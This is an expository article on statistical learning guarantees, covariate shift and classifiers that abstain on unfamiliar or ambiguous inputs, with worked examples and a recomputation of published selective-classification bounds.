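# Formal error guarantees for learned models and the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs

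## What a guarantee with a tolerance and a confidence level says

A formal error guarantee is a proved statement about how often a learned model will be wrong on inputs that were not in its training data. The usual form is "with probability at least 1−δ, the model's error rate is at most ε", where δ and ε are small numbers. Such guarantees come from statistical learning theory, a field that began with work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. They require few assumptions, but nearly all of them require later inputs to come from the same source as the training data. Another line of research, about as old, studies classifiers with a reject option, which can decline to answer some inputs. Both lines of research are relevant when later inputs come from a different source, because a model that can reject unfamiliar inputs can sometimes keep an error guarantee that it would lose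 if it had to answer every input.

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a lung scan. The inputs come from the training distribution P, which fixes how probable each input is. The error rate of a rule on P is the probability that it mislabels a random input from P. Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute this rate directly. The learner has only a sample of n labeled inputs, which the theory assumes are independent draws from P. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the framework's only unverifiable assumption. Langford gives the example of rain forecasting, where independence is a fair approximation for days that are far apart.

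### Tolerance and confidence

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the definition that most later work builds on. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm with a feasible running time can closely approximate any concept in the class, whatever the distribution of the examples. The algorithm has to succeed only with high probability, and success means a low error rate, not necessarily zero. Such statements were later called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the chance of success and "approximately" to the allowed error.

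Valiant used a single number for both the tolerance and the probability of exceeding it, and remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) use two in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, as does nearly everyone since. For every tolerance ε and every confidence level 1−δ, there must be a sample size n such that, for every P and every target concept in the class, the learner's rule has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ.

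An urn example from Valiant shows the difference between ε and δ. The urn holds a great many marbles of ten types, in unknown proportions, and someone wants a sample that contains every type, except perhaps some rare ones that together make up no more than 1% of the urn. By Valiant's bound, about 2,900 draws achieve this with a probability above 99%. The remaining chance, below 1%, that the sample misses types making up more than 1% of the urn corresponds to δ. Even a successful sample may lack a few rare types, and their share of the urn, at most 1%, corresponds to ε.

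δ concerns only the draw of the data. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own sample and trained their own model with δ = 0.001, then on average at most one would get a rule whose error exceeds the tolerance. The 99.9% confidence does not apply to the next input. A rule can satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong about a particular input every time it comes up, as long as the inputs it gets wrong are, taken together, rare enough under P.

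### Counting the rules

When the hypothesis class H (the set of rules from which the learner chooses) is finite, the proof takes a few lines. Blumer and colleagues give it for the realizable case, in which some rule in H is always right. The learner picks any rule that agrees with all n training examples. Call a rule bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1−ε, and therefore with all n independent examples with probability below (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

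n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million rules, a tolerance of 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the two logarithms are about 13.82 and 6.91, and the learner needs about 2,073 examples. Lowering δ to one in a million raises that number only to 2,764. Squaring the number of rules to a trillion, with δ still at 0.001, raises it only to 3,454. Halving the tolerance has a larger effect, doubling the number of examples needed.

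The proof works because the examples that expose the bad rules are drawn from P, the same distribution used to measure the error rate that makes a rule bad.

### Richer classes

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules. A halfspace classifier, for example, splits the input space with a flat boundary and labels each side, and the boundary can go in infinitely many places. For such a class ln|H| is infinite, so the VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, takes its place. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

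Suppose each rule labels the points inside some interval on a line positive and all others negative. Two points can receive any of the four possible labellings, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes of a plane, d is 4, and for halfspaces it is the number of dimensions plus one. A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, because enough small intervals can pick out any subset of a finite set of points.

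Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable for every P exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Intuitively, finiteness is necessary because if the rules can produce every labelling of some set of points, the labels of half the points carry no information about the other half. They also show that when d is finite, a sample of size n suffices if n is at least both (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε). The error rate therefore falls roughly like d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

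These formulas are a better guide to how the required sample size scales than to its actual value. For halfspaces in ten dimensions, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the upper bound is about 91,000 examples, while the lower bound in the same paper shows only that any learner needs at least 684. The number actually needed lies between the two, and may be much nearer the lower bound for a P that is easy to learn from.

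The agnostic case drops the assumption that some rule in the class is always right. Labels may be noisy, or the true boundary may be curved when the class contains only flat ones. Every rule in the class may then have a high error rate, so the guarantee becomes relative to the best of them, and the learner's error rate exceeds that rule's by at most ε. The required sample size grows like (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so the excess error shrinks like √(d/n). A tolerance ten times smaller requires roughly ten times the data in the realizable case and a hundred times in the agnostic one. In the realizable case, a single mistake shows that a rule is not the correct one, so about 300 examples are enough to detect a rule that errs 1% of the time. Distinguishing an error rate of 30% from one of 31% takes tens of thousands of examples, because both rules make many mistakes and the counts fluctuate.

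### Testing on fresh examples

All these bounds use the same examples to choose the rule and to estimate its error, so they need an extra term for the size or richness of the class. A simpler method is to hold back some labelled examples and test the finished classifier on them. If its error rate on P is r, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n fresh examples is (1−r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). This chance is below δ if r is larger than ln(1/δ)/n. A test with no mistakes therefore supports the claim that r ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, at confidence level 1−δ. For 3,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is ln(20)/3,000, or about 0.1%.

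If the classifier makes mistakes on the test, the binomial distribution (which describes the number of heads in a series of coin flips) gives the exact bound. Langford gives the example of a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. Its true error rate is between 30% and 47%, at 90% confidence. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. After a test with no mistakes, that interval has zero width, which would imply that the classifier never errs.

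The held-out bound does not depend on the hypothesis class, which is the main reason it is commonly used for large neural networks. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of adjustable weights. For a VC dimension of one million, the formula of Blumer and colleagues would require more than eight billion training examples at a tolerance of 1%. If a network makes no errors on 300 fresh examples, the held-out bound supports the same tolerance at 95% confidence, however many weights the network has.

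This bound holds only if the developer fixes the classifier before looking at the test examples. If the developer tries 1,000 candidate networks on the same 3,000 examples and keeps one that made no mistakes, the finite-class bound applies instead, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.33%. The test examples must also be fresh draws from P, which is a harder condition to meet.

### When the inputs come from elsewhere

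The test distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs that a model receives in use. Everything so far assumes that Q equals P. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly a model can perform when they differ. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.1% on P. An adversary tries ordinary inputs until one is misclassified, which takes about a thousand attempts, and then submits only that input. The error rate on Q is now 100%, but the original guarantee still holds because the input is as rare under P as before.

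This can also happen without malice. The same paper gives the example of a system trained only on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. During an epidemic, scans with these abnormalities arrive in large numbers. In terms of Valiant's urn, somebody is now drawing only from the types that the sample missed.

Both cases are examples of covariate shift, which *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) credits to Shimodaira (2000). Inputs are distributed differently under Q than under P, but the correct label for each input stays the same. Results about covariate shift therefore do not apply when correct labels change, for example when a legislature changes the law on which images are illegal.

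Part of the guarantee still holds under one further assumption, that the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds some number Λ. This ratio is how many times more probable an input x is under Q than under P. The error rate on Q is the sum of Q(x) over all misclassified inputs. Each term is at most Λ·P(x), so the error rate on Q is at most Λ times the error rate on P. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example in which P is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform on the lower half. Every input in the lower half is twice as probable under Q as under P, so the error rate can at most double.

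With Λ = 20, an error rate of 1% on P means the error rate on Q can be as high as 20%. The worst case occurs when all the mistakes fall on inputs that are twenty times more common under Q. Kalai and Kanade note that refusals are unnecessary when the density ratio has an upper bound. That is correct as a statement about what is learnable, since more data from P lowers the error on P and therefore the bound on Q, but it may not help much in practice. To bring the bound on Q back to 1%, the learner with a million rules would need a tolerance of 0.05% on P, and so about 41,000 examples instead of 2,073.

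Knowing Λ is also a problem. A standard remedy for covariate shift multiplies the loss on each training example by its density ratio, so that an average over data from P estimates an average over Q. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that the ratio is usually unknown and must itself be estimated. It cites evidence that the correction can have high variance and depend strongly on the estimation method, even for shifts that look minor.

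Without a bound on the ratio, the guarantee implies nothing about Q. Kalai and Kanade use the term "blind spots" for regions where P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not. Two rules can agree on every input that P can produce and disagree throughout a blind spot, and then no amount of data from P will show which of them is right there. Inputs from regions where P puts little or no probability are called out-of-distribution inputs. If a model has to answer on them, its answers are guesses unless someone has outside knowledge of how the labels extend to those regions.

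### Two reasons to refuse, and how to count mistakes

Refusal has an older and more familiar use, unrelated to a change of source, which is to reject ambiguous inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous if it lies in a region where the model cannot recover the right relation between inputs and labels. The two classes may overlap there, so that identical measurements have different labels, or the hypothesis class may be too limited to represent the true boundary. More data of the same kind will not help in either case. Chow's reject option deals with overlapping classes by rejecting an input when its most probable label is not probable enough.

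A novel input is one that lies far from all the training examples. The survey lists gaps in the training set, deliberate attacks, broken sensors and gradual drift among the causes. In this case, more training data from the region around the input would help.

The two reasons for rejection, ambiguity and novelty, require different evidence. A held-out test on labelled data from P measures the effect of ambiguity, because it counts the model's mistakes in the overlapping region. Unfamiliar inputs almost never occur in such a test, and the model's confidence does not reliably identify them. For example, a halfspace classifier that measures confidence by distance from the boundary is most confident far from it, where there may be no training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a separate filter, which compares an input with the training inputs and does not use the classifier, can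 typically detect only novelty, while ambiguity rejection becomes possible once the rejector can use the classifier's output.

A selective classifier is a classifier together with a rule that decides, input by input, whether to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and its rejection rate is the share that it refuses. Both depend on the distribution, so a coverage of 95% on P is compatible with a coverage of 10% on Q. There are two ways to count the mistakes, and they can give very different impressions. Accepted error is the probability that the model both answers an input and answers it wrongly. Selective risk, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) describes as risk normalized by coverage, is the share of wrong answers among the answers given:

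selective risk = accepted error / coverage.

A model that answers 2% of its inputs and gets all of those answers wrong has an accepted error of 2%, the same as a model that answers every input and gets 2% of them wrong.

| Behaviour of the model | Coverage | Accepted error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, 2% wrongly | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Answers half, one answer in 25 wrong | 50% | 2% | 4% |
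| Answers 2%, all wrongly | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Selective risk matters to someone who sees only the model's answers and has to act on them. But accepted error is more convenient for proofs, and some applied researchers prefer it too. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), which calls it generalized risk, uses it to compare models across all rejection thresholds. Each accepted mistake adds the same amount to accepted error, whereas its effect on selective risk depends on how many other inputs the model answers. If a model answers ten inputs out of a thousand, one wrong answer adds ten percentage points to the selective risk and a tenth of a point to the accepted error.

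Rejecting more inputs can never raise the accepted error, and rejecting all of them brings it to zero. A bound on accepted error is therefore useful only alongside a limit on rejections. No fixed limit is possible on Q, since Q might consist entirely of blind spots. PQ learning, the definition Goldwasser and colleagues propose, requires a low accepted error on Q and a low rejection rate on P.

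## Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

PQ learning allows a few wrong answers on Q, but an older definition allows none. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, require the learner to produce a program with three possible outputs: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The learner is reliable if the program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ, the rejection rate on P is at most ε. Valiant's definition uses ε to bound the error rate instead.

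Their example is the American tax rule on who counts as a dependent. The training data will probably not include an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. Because such cases are rare, a rule that is only approximately correct may misclassify her. A reliable program would output "I don't know".

Several groups have studied this model under different names. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning" in addition to Rivest and Sloan's "reliable and probably useful" learning.

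### Why a unanimous answer is right

The learner keeps every rule in the hypothesis class H that agrees with all the training examples. These rules form the version space. Given a new input x, the learner answers if all these rules give x the same label, and otherwise refuses.

In the realizable case, some rule f in H is always right, so f agrees with every training label and belongs to the version space. If all the rules in the version space give x the same label, that label is also f's, so it is correct.

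This argument holds whether x comes from P, from a different distribution Q, or from an adversary who knows the training data, so the accepted error is zero in every case and only the coverage depends on P. The correctness of the answers does not depend on δ either, because an unlucky sample leaves more rules in the version space, which can only cause more refusals and not wrong answers.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove that no learner with the same guarantee can answer more inputs. Suppose a learner answers "yes" to an input on which two surviving rules disagree. The training data would have been the same if the rule that gives "no" were the true one, so the answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

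The version space is often infinite, but the learner does not have to list it. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's method, the learner adds x to the training data with a positive label and checks whether any rule in H fits the enlarged set, then repeats the check with a negative label. If both labels are possible, the learner refuses to classify x. For halfspaces, each check determines whether a flat boundary can separate two finite sets of points, and fast algorithms exist for that.

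This test can also improve other methods of refusal. A common method for halfspaces rejects inputs close to the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener restricted it to rejecting only inputs on which the consistent rules disagree, and got a better trade-off between risk and coverage.

### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose an engineer tests cables of one type, which all snap above the same unknown load t. Cables hold at 200, 500 and 700 kilograms and snap at 760 and 900. The hypothesis class consists of all rules of the form "snaps above t". Every rule that fits the data has t between 700 and 760, so the learner declines to answer only for loads in that range. It can safely answer that a load of 50,000 kilograms will snap the cable, although that is more than fifty times the heaviest load in the data.

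A filter that rejects inputs far from the training data would do the opposite here, rejecting 50,000 kilograms and accepting 730, even though the data do not determine the answer for 730. An unfamiliar input can therefore still be answerable if the hypothesis class determines how the labels continue outside the training range.

Thresholds also give good coverage with a modest number of examples. If the sample includes a point from the stretch just below t that has probability ε/2 under P, and another from the similar stretch just above t, the gap in which the learner refuses has probability at most ε. The chance that n examples miss at least one of these stretches is at most 2e^(−εn/2). For a rejection rate of at most 1% on P with δ = 0.001, about 1,521 examples are enough, whatever P is.

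Intervals are harder. Suppose seeds germinate only within some range of temperatures, which the learner must find. Seeds germinate at 12, 18 and 25 degrees but not at 5 or 33. Every interval that fits these data contains all temperatures from 12 to 25, so the learner answers "yes" there. It answers "no" at 5 degrees and below and at 33 and above. It must refuse to answer between 5 and 12 and between 25 and 33.

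If no seed has germinated in any trial, the learner can answer almost nothing. Between any two temperatures in the data there is room for a narrow interval that fits all the trials, so the learner must refuse every temperature that it has not seen. More data may not help. For every sample size n, there are intervals so improbable under P that the sample will almost certainly miss them. An ordinary learner would answer "never germinates", and its error rate on P would be tiny. (Unlabelled inputs from Q make it possible to refuse less, at the price of a few errors.)

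### How many examples it takes

For a finite class, coverage on P approaches 100% as the sample grows. The learner refuses an input only when the surviving rules disagree, so at least one of them must be wrong about it. If each surviving rule has an error rate of at most ε/|H|, the inputs that at least one of them gets wrong make up at most a share ε of all inputs, so the rejection rate is at most ε. This requires an error tolerance |H| times smaller than an ordinary learner needs.

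El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a somewhat better bound, in which

n ≥ (|H|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. The ordinary bound has ln|H| where this one has |H|·ln 2. The difference arises because an ordinary learner has to exclude single bad rules, whereas here the proof has to exclude every set of rules that might survive together and disagree too often, and there can be 2^|H| such sets. With a million rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives about 69 million examples. An ordinary learner needs 2,073 for an error rate of 1%.

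Some classes need that many, up to a constant factor. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, each rule labels a single point positive and all the others negative. A negative training example eliminates only one rule, and the learner must refuse the points that the remaining rules label positive.

Rivest and Sloan keep the computation manageable by having a teacher divide a complicated concept into simple steps. For the tax rule, the learner might first learn "my child or my parent", then "under 19 or in college", and later combine the two. Each step has a limited number of candidate formulas, and the learner keeps all those that fit the examples. In later steps it uses only training examples on which the remaining candidates for each earlier step all agree, so it knows the correct values of the earlier subconcepts. When the final program outputs "I don't know", the learner can tell which subconcept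 caused this and ask the teacher for more examples of it. The method requires a teacher who knows how to divide up the concept.

For infinite classes, a finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning but not for learning that requires every consistent rule to agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with halfspaces in the plane. P is uniform on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between them separates the positive inputs from the negative ones. An unseen point on an arc lies slightly closer to the other arc than the line joining its sampled neighbours does, so some boundary fits all the data but cuts this point off from the rest of its class. The learner must therefore refuse every point it has not seen, and its coverage on P is zero for every sample size. An ordinary learner can pick any line that fits the data, and its error rate will still fall as the sample grows.

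This example depends on an unusual P. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that when P is a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters), coverage for halfspaces approaches 100%. In k dimensions, their bound on the rejection rate shrinks like (ln n)^(k²)/n. The numerator is a manageable (ln n)⁴ in two dimensions, but in ten it is (ln n)¹⁰⁰, which makes the bound useless for any realistic sample size.

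The results for rectangles are worse. Kivinen's *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (1992) shows that no finite sample is enough to learn rectangles reliably and usefully for every P. Kivinen's earlier *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions* (1990) covers the case in which P is uniform and Q equals P. According to Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2020), Kivinen proved that rectangles require exponentially many examples even in this case. They write that researchers had largely abandoned the model by the early 1990s as a result, and that El-Yaniv and Wiener later took it up again.

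Such numbers can arise in a simple case. Suppose an input consists of 30 measurements, each uniform between 0 and 1, and is positive if all 30 are above one half. The positive inputs form a rectangle in 30 dimensions with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. After a million examples, the learner has almost certainly seen no positive ones. Some tiny rectangle around any unseen input would fit the data, so the learner has to refuse that input, even though always answering "negative" would be wrong on only about one input in a billion.

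Hopkins and colleagues give a similar result for halfspaces when P is uniform on a ball in k dimensions. The number of labelled examples grows as (1/ε)^((k+1)/2), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on k. For ten dimensions and a rejection rate of 1%, that expression is 10¹¹, while ordinary learning requires on the order of k/ε, or 1,000. They also found that if the learner can ask which of two inputs lies further towards the positive side, it needs only slightly more examples than an ordinary learner, as long as P is not too concentrated or too spread out. A doctor might supply such comparisons by judging which of two patients is more seriously ill. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) extends this approach to other classes and kinds of question, and to learners with very little memory.

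### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Sometimes there is no fixed P from which to draw a training sample. A robot exploring a building, for example, influences which examples it sees next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents the KWIK learning framework for such cases. In its simplest, noise-free form, inputs arrive one by one in any order, and the learner must either answer correctly or output "I don't know". After a refusal, it receives the correct label. The aim is to limit the total number of refusals, because a rejection rate is undefined without P.

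*Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016), a page on AI alignment, motivates this approach by arguing that the usual guarantees are too weak when later inputs do not always resemble the training data and a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic. It considers a system that predicts how people would answer questions. The system should indicate when a prediction may be unreliable, so that its developers can collect a human answer instead.

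The unanimity rule works here too. After each refusal, the learner sees the correct label and can discard at least one surviving rule that got it wrong. A class of N rules therefore leads to at most N−1 refusals, though for a million rules that is still 999,999. An infinite class may have no limit; in the cable example, an adversary can always choose the next load inside the remaining gap. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that intervals on a line are impossible to learn in these online settings.

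Allowing a few mistakes sharply reduces the number of refusals. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study learning models between KWIK learning, which allows no mistakes, and the older mistake-bound model, which allows no refusals.

Suppose a learner with a million rules is allowed one mistake. It gives the majority answer when at most 1,000 surviving rules disagree, and otherwise refuses. Each refusal eliminates more than 1,000 rules, so the learner refuses fewer than 1,000 times under this policy. If an answer is wrong, at most 1,000 rules survive, and the learner then answers only when all of them agree, which adds at most 999 refusals. Allowing one mistake thus lowers the limit from 999,999 refusals to fewer than 2,000. A learner that never refuses and always follows the majority makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates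 at least half of the surviving rules.

For any finite class, Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm that minimizes refusals for a given number of permitted mistakes. It is too slow for large classes, but they also give fast algorithms for halfspaces and for rules of the form "positive if any of these attributes is present".

### A wrong label or a missing rule

The proof of correctness requires the true rule to be in the version space, and a single wrong label can remove it. Suppose the cables snap above 720 kilograms, but someone records the test at 760 as "held". The surviving rules now put the threshold between 760 and 900, so they all predict that a cable will hold any load between 720 and 760. The learner therefore gives a wrong answer for every load in that range, and nothing in the data indicates a problem.

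Other recording errors are easier to notice. If the test at 200 kilograms is recorded as "snapped", no threshold fits the data and the version space is empty. A programmer still has to check for this case explicitly, because the two-label test refuses only when both labels are possible, and neither is possible when the version space is empty.

Rivest and Sloan remark that their method can be modified to tolerate some wrong labels, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), treat the agnostic case. Their learner can match the performance of the best rule in the class on the inputs that it answers, and under certain conditions on the problem its rejection rate shrinks as the sample grows. But the best rule may itself be wrong, so the answers are no longer certain to be correct. (Reliable agnostic learning, a different relaxation, aims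 to avoid nearly all mistakes of one kind, such as false positives.)

A missing rule can do more damage than a wrong label, especially on out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose all the germination trials were run at 25 degrees or below, and the developer chose threshold rules of the form "germinates above t". These rules fit the data perfectly, but at 90 degrees they all predict germination, although the heat would kill the seeds. A held-out test would not reveal the error, because its examples also stop at 25 degrees. The realizability assumption has to hold for every input the learner might answer, including inputs that P never produces.

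If the class contained interval rules instead, the learner would refuse to answer for every temperature above 25 degrees. Adding rules to the class can only add to the version space, so the class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the consistent rules agree unanimously less often. If the class contains every possible rule, it must contain the true one, but the learner can answer only for inputs already in its training data.

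## An image classifier with a guaranteed error rate

Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling of their training images, so a classifier using the unanimity rule would refuse nearly everything. Researchers working on image classifiers therefore accept some wrong answers and try to limit their share. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied the reject option for character recognition in 1957 and the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970.

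Suppose a machine reads postcodes. Sending a letter to the wrong town costs 2 euros, and having a clerk read the envelope instead costs 10 cents. If the most probable reading is right with probability p, answering costs 2(1−p) euros on average, so the machine should refuse whenever 1−p is above 5%. Chow's rule is to refuse when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, replaces this ratio with a tolerance ε, so the machine refuses if the probability of the best label is below 1−ε.

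The rule is optimal if the costs and the probabilities are known, but often neither is. It is hard to assign a cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver. A neural network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers sum to one, but the number for the class it picks is often higher than the true probability.

### Searching for a threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) avoids both problems with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). SGR takes a trained network and a tolerance ε, and searches for a refusal rule that keeps the selective risk on P at or below ε, at confidence level 1−δ. It makes no assumption about the hypothesis class, but it needs m labelled calibration images drawn from P and not used in training.

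SGR also needs a confidence score that ranks images from least to most trustworthy. This score is unrelated to the confidence level 1−δ. The simplest choice is the softmax response, the largest of the network's outputs. SGR uses only the ranking, so it does not matter if the outputs are too high as probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried running each image through the network many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the output varied. This did worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the classifier answered 60% of images, the error rate was above 20%, compared with 10% for the softmax response.

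Each threshold on the score gives one coverage and one selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. SGR looks for the point with the highest coverage at which it can certify that the risk is within the tolerance.

It sorts the calibration images by score and first tries the score of the middle image as the threshold. If the network mislabels E of the M images at or above the threshold, SGR computes the exact binomial bound b, which is the solution of

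Σ C(M, j) · bʲ · (1−b)^(M−j) = δ/k, with j running from 0 to E.

The bound b is the error rate at which the probability of E or fewer mistakes would be δ/k, where k is the number of steps in the search, log₂ m rounded up. If b is below ε, SGR lowers the threshold and accepts more images. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, and SGR outputs the last threshold and its bound.

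With 5,000 calibration images, k is 13. Take ε = 1% and δ = 0.001. The first threshold accepts 2,500 images, and if the network gets five of them wrong, b is about 0.8%. SGR then tries accepting 3,750. If 27 of those are wrong, the observed error rate is only 0.72%, but b is about 1.4%. This is above ε, so the next attempt accepts 3,125.

Dividing δ by 13 is meant to keep the chance that any of the 13 bounds fails below δ, and it only modestly increases the number of images needed. If the network makes no mistakes, certifying a 1% error rate takes 943 accepted images, compared with 688 for a single test at the full δ. The choice of bound matters more. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares the exact binomial bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a common, simpler formula. With 200 calibration points, a tolerance of 5% and δ = 0.1 split over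 all the points, the binomial bound requires 149 accepted points without a mistake. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,520, more than the 200 available, so it could not certify even a perfect detector.

Small calibration sets also limit how low the exact bound can go. One of the NIPS reviews of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that with 500 images and δ = 0.001, SGR cannot certify any tolerance below 1.8%, whatever the data. The algorithm still outputs a threshold in such cases, but its bound is above the tolerance, so a user has to check the bound too.

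### The results of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right on about 93.5% of images. They split 10,000 held-out images at random into two halves, ran SGR on one half and measured the result on the other. For a tolerance of 1% at δ = 0.001, they reported a coverage of about 78%. For a tolerance of 2% on ImageNet, they reported a coverage of almost 60%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

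But the printed bounds do not agree with the formula. In the first CIFAR-10 result, SGR accepted 3,911 of 5,000 calibration images (78.22%), and the classifier misclassified 31 of them (0.79%). Solving the equation above with these counts and δ/k = 0.001/13 gives a bound of 1.48%, not the printed 0.99%. The ImageNet result has the same problem, but the gap is smaller.

| Result | Accepted calibration images | Mistakes | Printed bound | Bound from the formula | Error rate on the other half |
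|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tolerance 1% | 3,911 | 31 | 0.99% | 1.48% | 0.92% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50 network), tolerance 2% | about 14,845 | about 269 | 2.00% | 2.27% | 1.89% |

Even the full δ of 0.001 would give 1.34% for CIFAR-10, so splitting δ does not explain the difference. A bound of 0.99% would hold with only about 88% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv's released code solves the same equation with the same split, so it should also give about 1.48%. These figures come from the June 2017 version of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The abstract of the conference version still features the 2% figure for ImageNet.

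The error rates measured on the other halves are unaffected and are below the tolerances. But a measured rate of 0.92% is a weaker assurance than a certified bound of 1%. Certifying 1% with 3,911 accepted images would have required the network to make at most 17 mistakes, an observed rate of 0.43%. To reach that rate, SGR would have had to raise the threshold, and the network would have answered fewer than 78% of the images. Alternatively, at an observed rate of 0.79%, SGR would have needed roughly 30,000 accepted calibration images.

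### When the data choose the threshold

The proof has a separate weakness. The binomial bound holds only for a threshold chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch applies it to each of the 13 thresholds as if they were fixed, but SGR's choice of thresholds depends on the mistakes it has already counted. Dividing δ by 13 accounts for the thresholds the search tried, but not for the thousands it might have tried if the labels had been different.

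Searching L candidates in this way can raise the chance of failure from δ to as much as Lδ, as *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) points out. This worst case is pessimistic, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases and tend to fail together. The gap in the proof therefore leaves the stated δ unproven, but it does not mean that SGR fails often.

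A cautious fix is to divide δ by the number of calibration images, as Zhou and Wang do. This raises the bound for the CIFAR-10 result to about 1.8%. Another is to test the finished classifier on fresh images. The second half of Geifman and El-Yaniv's data would work, since SGR never used it. The classifier accepts 3,928 of these images and gets about 36 wrong, which gives a bound of about 1.5% at the full δ of 0.001.

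*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a more efficient method. The developer fixes a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration data, then uses the same binomial calculation to test, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds ε. The developer can divide δ by the number of thresholds, which makes all the tests valid at once, or use fixed-sequence testing, which starts at the strictest threshold and moves towards laxer ones, using the full δ each time and stopping at the first hypothesis the test fails to reject.

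Fixed-sequence testing does not need to divide δ. It cannot certify any threshold whose true selective risk is above ε without certifying the earliest such threshold in the list, and the chance of that is at most δ. The order must be fixed in advance, and a good order matters because the procedure stops immediately if the strictest threshold accepts too few images to certify anything. In their ImageNet experiment, with 5,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

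A CIFAR-10 experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows the practical effect of dividing δ. Gogulapati fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size in advance and divided δ = 0.05 among them. With 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 5%, the best rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. The tolerance was more than twice the observed error rate because the bound has to allow for an unlucky sample. With 250 calibration images, even a rule that made no mistakes would have to accept at least 171 of them to be certified.

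Two of the NIPS reviewers asked whether these methods were necessary, since a developer could simply take the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is within the tolerance. Zhou and Wang tried this on synthetic data with 200 calibration points. At a tolerance of 5%, the true error rate exceeded the tolerance in 49% to 73% of trials, but it never did when they used the exact binomial bound. However, the binomial bound often certified almost nothing, because the simulated detectors were too weak for that tolerance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) reports a similar result for models that choose among options described in text. Thresholds based on observed accuracy fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while those chosen by Learn then Test met it in all of them.

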